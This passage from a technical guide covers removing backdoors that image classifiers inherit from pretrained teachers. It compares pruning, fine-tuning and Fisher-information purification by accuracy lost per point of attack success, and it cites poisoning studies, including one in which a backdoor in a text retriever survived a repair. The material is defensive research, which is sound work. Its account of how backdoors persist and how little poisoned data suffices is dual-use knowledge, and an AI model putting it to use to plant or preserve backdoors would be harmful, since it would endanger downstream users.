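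A later user may train for longer or at a different learning rate, so it helps to try several training schedules and judge the repair by the worst result. Retuning with a few triggered images is a harsher check. If the repaired model passes, that is stronger evidence than passing clean fine-tuning, provided a clean model retuned the same way keeps a low ASR. A failure shows that the model can relearn the backdoor quickly, though this may not happen in ordinary use.

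### What a planted trigger can show

Defenders rarely have the real trigger, so they have to run this procedure on a test model in which they have planted a backdoor, preferably a copy of a clean teacher with the same architecture.

Suppose the defender plants Poison-then-Hide in the copy and prunes the resulting student, and the flip rate drops to 5% but rises to 40% after further fine-tuning. The defender now knows that pruning, as they applied it, doesn't reliably remove this kind of backdoor on their task. They can reject the method without knowing whether the suspect teacher has a backdoor.

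If the flip rate stays near zero instead, the defender knows only that the repair removed one attack, with one trigger, from one teacher, and that the backdoor did not return under the training they tried. Whoever attacked the suspect teacher may have used another trigger or optimised the backdoor for longer. The result is some reason to prefer this repair to one that failed, but it doesn't show that the suspect model is free of backdoors.

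Planting the known backdoor in a copy of the suspect teacher would not solve this problem. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports an experiment on a text retriever, a model that selects documents for a query. The researchers adapted a defence that plants a second backdoor in the suspect model and then removes it, in the hope of removing the original too. In a check on 512 training pairs, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted. A defender who could test only the planted trigger would have concluded that the repair had worked.

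The defender can still search the suspect model for a trigger, and should repeat the search after the further fine-tuning. A backdoor that has almost no effect right after the repair may be easier to find once it is active again.

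## Deciding how much accuracy to give up

The defences that weaken a backdoor most usually also make the classifier less accurate. How much accuracy to give up depends on how much harm an attack would do compared with an ordinary mistake. Some losses are avoidable, so it helps to know where they come from.

### Why repairs lower accuracy

Accuracy can fall because the backdoor and the real classes share features, because the user has too little clean data, or because large changes to the weights erase useful knowledge inherited from the teacher.

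The evidence that the backdoor and the real classes share features comes mainly from Jin and colleagues, who found that encoders with higher clean accuracy before release tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning. They compared copies of an encoder saved during poisoning. ASR passed 90% when clean accuracy on aerial scenes was still about 20%, so the later copies differed mainly in how well they had learned the real classes. If the backdoor and the real classes do share features, pruning those features damages both. But the evidence is indirect, and the older Hibernated Backdoor does not fit the pattern. Its encoders reached 68% clean accuracy before release, yet ASR after fine-tuning was only 12%, and the more accurate encoders kept slightly less of the backdoor.

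If features are shared, the remedy is to keep them and train the classifier to ignore a reconstructed trigger. CLIP-Inspector did this while losing almost no accuracy, but MARTINI, whose reconstruction was probably poor, lost 30 points of accuracy without lowering the attack success rate.

In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of scarce data by using between 10 and 500 clean images to repair a ten-class CIFAR-10 model containing a BadNets backdoor. The model was 92.96% accurate before repair. FIP is their Fisher-information purification method.

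| Clean images | Accuracy after ANP | Accuracy after FT-SAM | Accuracy after FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.28% | 74.10% | 83.82% |
| 50 | 83.99% | 83.63% | 86.82% |
| 100 | 84.47% | 83.71% | 86.90% |
| 500 | 85.96% | 86.17% | 89.32% |

More data also made the repairs more effective. ANP, which prunes sensitive neurons, left an ASR of 64.7% with ten clean images and 2.8% with 500. Collecting clean images is therefore the only remedy that improves both accuracy and security. A user who can't collect more can train fewer parameters instead. The fast version of FIP splits each weight matrix into fixed directions and a short list of strengths, and trains only the strengths. In one example layer, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 819,200 to 256. Across eight attacks, the fast version was about half a percentage point more accurate than training every weight.

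The same experiments show what happens when a repair changes the wrong weights. FIP adds a penalty to its training loss:

penalty = Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

Here θ̄_i is a weight's value before the repair, θ_i is its current value, and F_i measures how strongly the model's predictions on clean images depend on that weight. The penalty raised average accuracy over the eight attacks from 86.9% to 89.6% and ASR by less than 0.1 points, so the extra 2.7 points of accuracy lost without it added almost no security. However, the eight attacks used ordinary backdoors. If an inherited backdoor depends on the same weights as the user's task, the penalty might preserve the backdoor too.

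A fine-tuned model can lose the teacher's abilities and still do the user's task well. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on tissue images, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 0.1%, but it classified 99% of the tissue images correctly. Part of the fall may have occurred only because the old ImageNet classification layer no longer fitted the changed features. Losing the teacher's abilities matters when the user has too little data to replace them.

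A user can partly separate these causes by repairing a clean model, which has no backdoor to share features with. On ImageNet, FIP lowered a clean model's accuracy by 1.6 points and that of backdoored models by an average of 2.4. On Tiny-ImageNet the losses were 2.9 and 3.1 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the repair itself. This comparison is rough, because FT-SAM lowered the clean ImageNet model's accuracy more (5.4 points) than that of the backdoored ones (4.2).

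### Is there a fixed exchange rate?

Deciding how much accuracy to give up would be simple if each point lost reduced ASR by the same amount. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) report such a relationship in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*. Their attack can make a model assign an image to any class the attacker chooses. The trigger is a small grid of black and white squares that encodes the chosen class, and ASR is an average over all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They trained ResNet-18 models from scratch on data that included 2,000, 5,000 or 8,000 poisoned images, then applied four defences. Each defence had about 12,800 clean images, or about 13 per class, and they stopped it if clean accuracy fell by more than 2%.

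| Defence | ASR, 2,000 poisoned images | ASR, 8,000 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5% | 95.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.4% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 73.9% | 95.3% |

The 2% limit tightly restricted some defences. Fine-pruning at its usual rate exceeded the limit, so Schneider and colleagues cut the rate to 0.1% of the last convolutional layer. That layer has 512 channels in a standard ResNet-18, so 0.1% is less than one channel, and the defence was hardly more than fine-tuning.

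In an appendix, they state that the trade-off between a defence's effectiveness and the permitted loss of accuracy is linear:

remaining ASR ≈ initial ASR − k × accuracy given up

The graph supporting this claim covers only fine-tuning. Defences such as Neural Cleanse are treated as an exception because they hardly reduce clean accuracy, so a looser limit on accuracy loss would not make them stronger. Neural Cleanse achieved the largest reduction against the weakest version of the attack, although it looks for one unusual class and this attack targets every class.

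Even for fine-tuning, users can't look up a single value of k, because it varies with the number of poisoned images and the amount of clean data. If fine-tuning used its whole allowance of two points, k would be about 5 against 2,000 poisoned images and about 0.1 against 8,000. If those rates held, removing the backdoor completely would lower accuracy by roughly 16 points in the first case, and in the second, accuracy would reach zero long before ASR did. With about 40% of the training set, or 512,000 clean images, and a higher learning rate, fine-tuning removed the weakest version of the backdoor completely while staying within the 2% limit.

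Schneider and colleagues did not study backdoors inherited through fine-tuning. The 2019 results on faces are far from linear, because ASR did not fall at all until Yao and colleagues retrained the layers that contained the backdoor. Before that point, giving up accuracy by retraining more layers would not have lowered ASR.

The closest match for an inherited backdoor is the test in which Jin and colleagues added noise to UC Merced's aerial scenes. From the lowest noise level to the highest, the student lost 0.42, 0.34, 0.27 and 0.43 points of accuracy for each one-point fall in ASR. The rate is fairly steady, but in the last step, from moderate to heavy noise, the student lost 0.72 points of accuracy for each further one-point fall. The confidence intervals are also wide.

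In newer results on ordinary backdoors, the accuracy lost per point of ASR reduction depends heavily on the method. Iwahana and colleagues gave nine repair methods 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six attacks, fine-pruning lost 0.25 points of accuracy while lowering ASR by 80 points, or 0.003 per point. TSBD lost 14 points to lower ASR by 52, or 0.27 per point. Their own method has a setting, β, that controls how much the training favours removal over accuracy, and they used 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on traffic signs and 0.1 on TinyImageNet. A roughly straight line may describe the trade-off as a user turns up one defence on one model, but it doesn't predict the accuracy lost with a different defence or model.

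### The cost of each point of ASR removed

For a particular test, the rate is easy to calculate:

cost per point = accuracy lost / ASR removed

The table applies this to Jin and colleagues' pruning tests on aerial scenes. Without pruning, the student's accuracy was 92.87% and its ASR was 87.05%.

| Option | Accuracy lost | ASR removed | Cost per point | ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune the student | 31.18 | 66.92 | 0.47 | 20.13% |
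| Prune the teacher, then fine-tune | 0.65 | 26.59 | 0.02 | 60.46% |
| Prune the student, then fine-tune again | 0.49 | 39.42 | 0.01 | 47.63% |

Pruning the teacher first loses about a twentieth as much accuracy per point of ASR removed as pruning the student. But the trigger still works on 60% of images, which can be unacceptable. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, and three independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one. With an ASR of 20%, the chance would still be 49%. Losing little accuracy per point is therefore useful only if the remaining ASR is low enough for the application.

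On these averages, pruning the student and then fine-tuning it again gives a lower ASR and higher accuracy than pruning the teacher, although the confidence intervals for ASR overlap. It also changes the case for pruning the student without fine-tuning it again, which lowers ASR by another 27.5 points but accuracy by another 30.7. That is 1.12 points of accuracy lost for each further point of ASR, more than twice the average of 0.47. A user choosing between two repairs should compare them with each other in this way, as well as with doing nothing.

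### A worked decision

To compare errors with attacks, count an ordinary mistake as one unit of harm and a successful attack as h units. Let q be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, A the clean accuracy and R the ASR, both as fractions. Then

average harm per input = (1 − q)(1 − A) + q·h·R

Pruning the student lowers A by 0.3118 and R by 0.6692. It reduces the total harm when

q·h × 0.6692 > (1 − q) × 0.3118

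If q is small, this means q·h must exceed about 0.47. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger, a successful attack would have to be about 470 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

Suppose the classifier handles 100,000 images, of which 100 carry the trigger:

| Option | Ordinary mistakes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7,123 | 87 |
| Prune the student, then fine-tune again | 7,612 | 48 |
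| Prune the student | 38,272 | 20 |

Pruning alone prevents 67 attacks but causes about 31,000 extra mistakes. That would be unreasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it might be reasonable if a mistake meant a few seconds' delay and an attack meant a serious break-in. Fine-tuning the pruned student again prevents only 39 attacks, but it causes only about 12 extra mistakes for each attack prevented. At this value of q, pruning followed by fine-tuning is better than doing nothing when h exceeds about 12, and pruning alone is the best of the three options only when h exceeds about 1,100.

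The same reasoning can set the limit on lost accuracy before a test:

largest acceptable loss ≈ q·h × expected fall in ASR

If a defence would reduce ASR from 87% to the base rate of about 2%, a two-point limit on accuracy loss is right when q·h is about 0.024. If one input in a thousand is triggered, this means an attack is about 24 times as harmful as a mistake. For a five-point limit, the figure is about 59 times. A user who believes an attack would be hundreds of times worse than a mistake should allow a larger loss than either limit, provided the defence would actually remove the backdoor.

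The weak point of the calculation is q, which a user without the trigger cannot measure. If one teacher in 100 had a backdoor, and one input in 1,000 carried the trigger when it did, the overall share would be one in 100,000. Pruning the student would then be worthwhile only if h exceeded about 47,000, assuming that pruning damaged clean models as much as backdoored ones. A more practical approach is to find the value of q at which the decision changes and ask whether an attacker could plausibly reach it.

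Attackers also choose when to strike, whereas the formula assumes that triggered images arrive at random and do the same harm each time. An attacker might use the trigger once, on the night when a building holds something valuable. Then q would be tiny and h very large, and an average over all inputs would be a poor guide. The user would do better to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make, the chance that at least one succeeds and the harm it would cause. Limiting repeated attempts, or requiring a second check for the most sensitive decisions, reduces that harm without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

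### Costs that average accuracy hides

A small average loss of accuracy can include a large loss for one class. In a test set with 45 classes of equal size, a classifier could stop recognising one class altogether and lose only 2.2 points of accuracy. With 1,000 classes, a two-point limit would allow it to stop recognising 20. If a face recogniser controls a door, each lost class is a person who can no longer open it. The user should compare accuracy class by class before and after the repair, and set a limit for the worst class as well as for the average.

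Average ASR hides similar differences between classes. Against the model trained with 2,000 poisoned images, the attack by Schneider and colleagues had an average ASR of about 81%, but the median class had an ASR of 98% and at least one class had an ASR of zero. A defence that lowered the average by ten points could leave the attack just as effective on the classes that matter most to the user.

Mistakes within a class are not always equally serious, either. In the tissue experiments, Jin and colleagues chose "no tumour" as the target class because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. Clean accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one mistake each. If a repair caused ten more missed tumours and ten fewer false alarms, accuracy would not change, although most patients would consider the repaired model worse. In such cases the user can replace 1 − A in the harm formula with a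 sum that weights each kind of mistake separately.

A defence can also reject clean inputs, which doesn't show up in the model's accuracy. DeDe left the student's own accuracy unchanged but rejected 79% of clean images, and a comparison with the other defences should include the work of examining those images.

The repair often takes little computing time. Fast FIP took about 21 seconds on one graphics card for a small CIFAR-10 model, compared with 92 seconds when Karim and colleagues trained every weight. Testing the repair takes longer. Jin and colleagues needed 30 minutes to six hours to plant and activate their backdoor once, so a defender who planted it in five test models would need 2.5 to 30 hours before trying any defence.

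Clean data can cost much more than computing. Fine-tuning needed 512,000 images to remove the universal backdoor, and one person would take about 700 hours to check them at five seconds each. Images used for the repair also can't be used to measure its effect, and a user with a few dozen images per class may not have enough for both.

### Using a different teacher

A user can also discard the suspect teacher and fine-tune one of known origin, which limits how much accuracy is worth giving up for a repair. The pruned student was 61.69% accurate on aerial scenes, so any clean teacher that gave a more accurate student would also be more secure. The student that was pruned and fine-tuned again was 92.38% accurate, and whether a clean teacher would be better than that repair depends on the harm from an attack. If q·h is 0.1, as it would be with one triggered input in a thousand and attacks 100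 times as harmful as mistakes, a clean teacher would be better if its student was more than about 88% accurate.

Replacing the teacher may not lower accuracy. In the same experiments, students built from CLIP were 95.10% accurate on aerial scenes, compared with 92.87% for students built from ResNet-50. Both teachers were backdoored, so neither would be a safe replacement, but the gap shows that the choice of teacher can affect accuracy more than a mild repair, which lowers it by half a point.

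A teacher from a known, honest publisher may still contain a backdoor, because the publisher may have trained it on images collected from the web, where anyone can plant poisoned ones. Schneider and colleagues needed to poison only 0.16% of the training images to reach an ASR of 80% over 1,000 classes, and they cite earlier work showing that an attacker could tamper with more than 0.15% of some web-scale datasets. Documentation of the training data and how the publisher checked them gives the user more assurance than a familiar name. If the suspect teacher is the only one suited to the task, the user has to compare the best available repair with training from scratch, or with not using a classifier for that decision.
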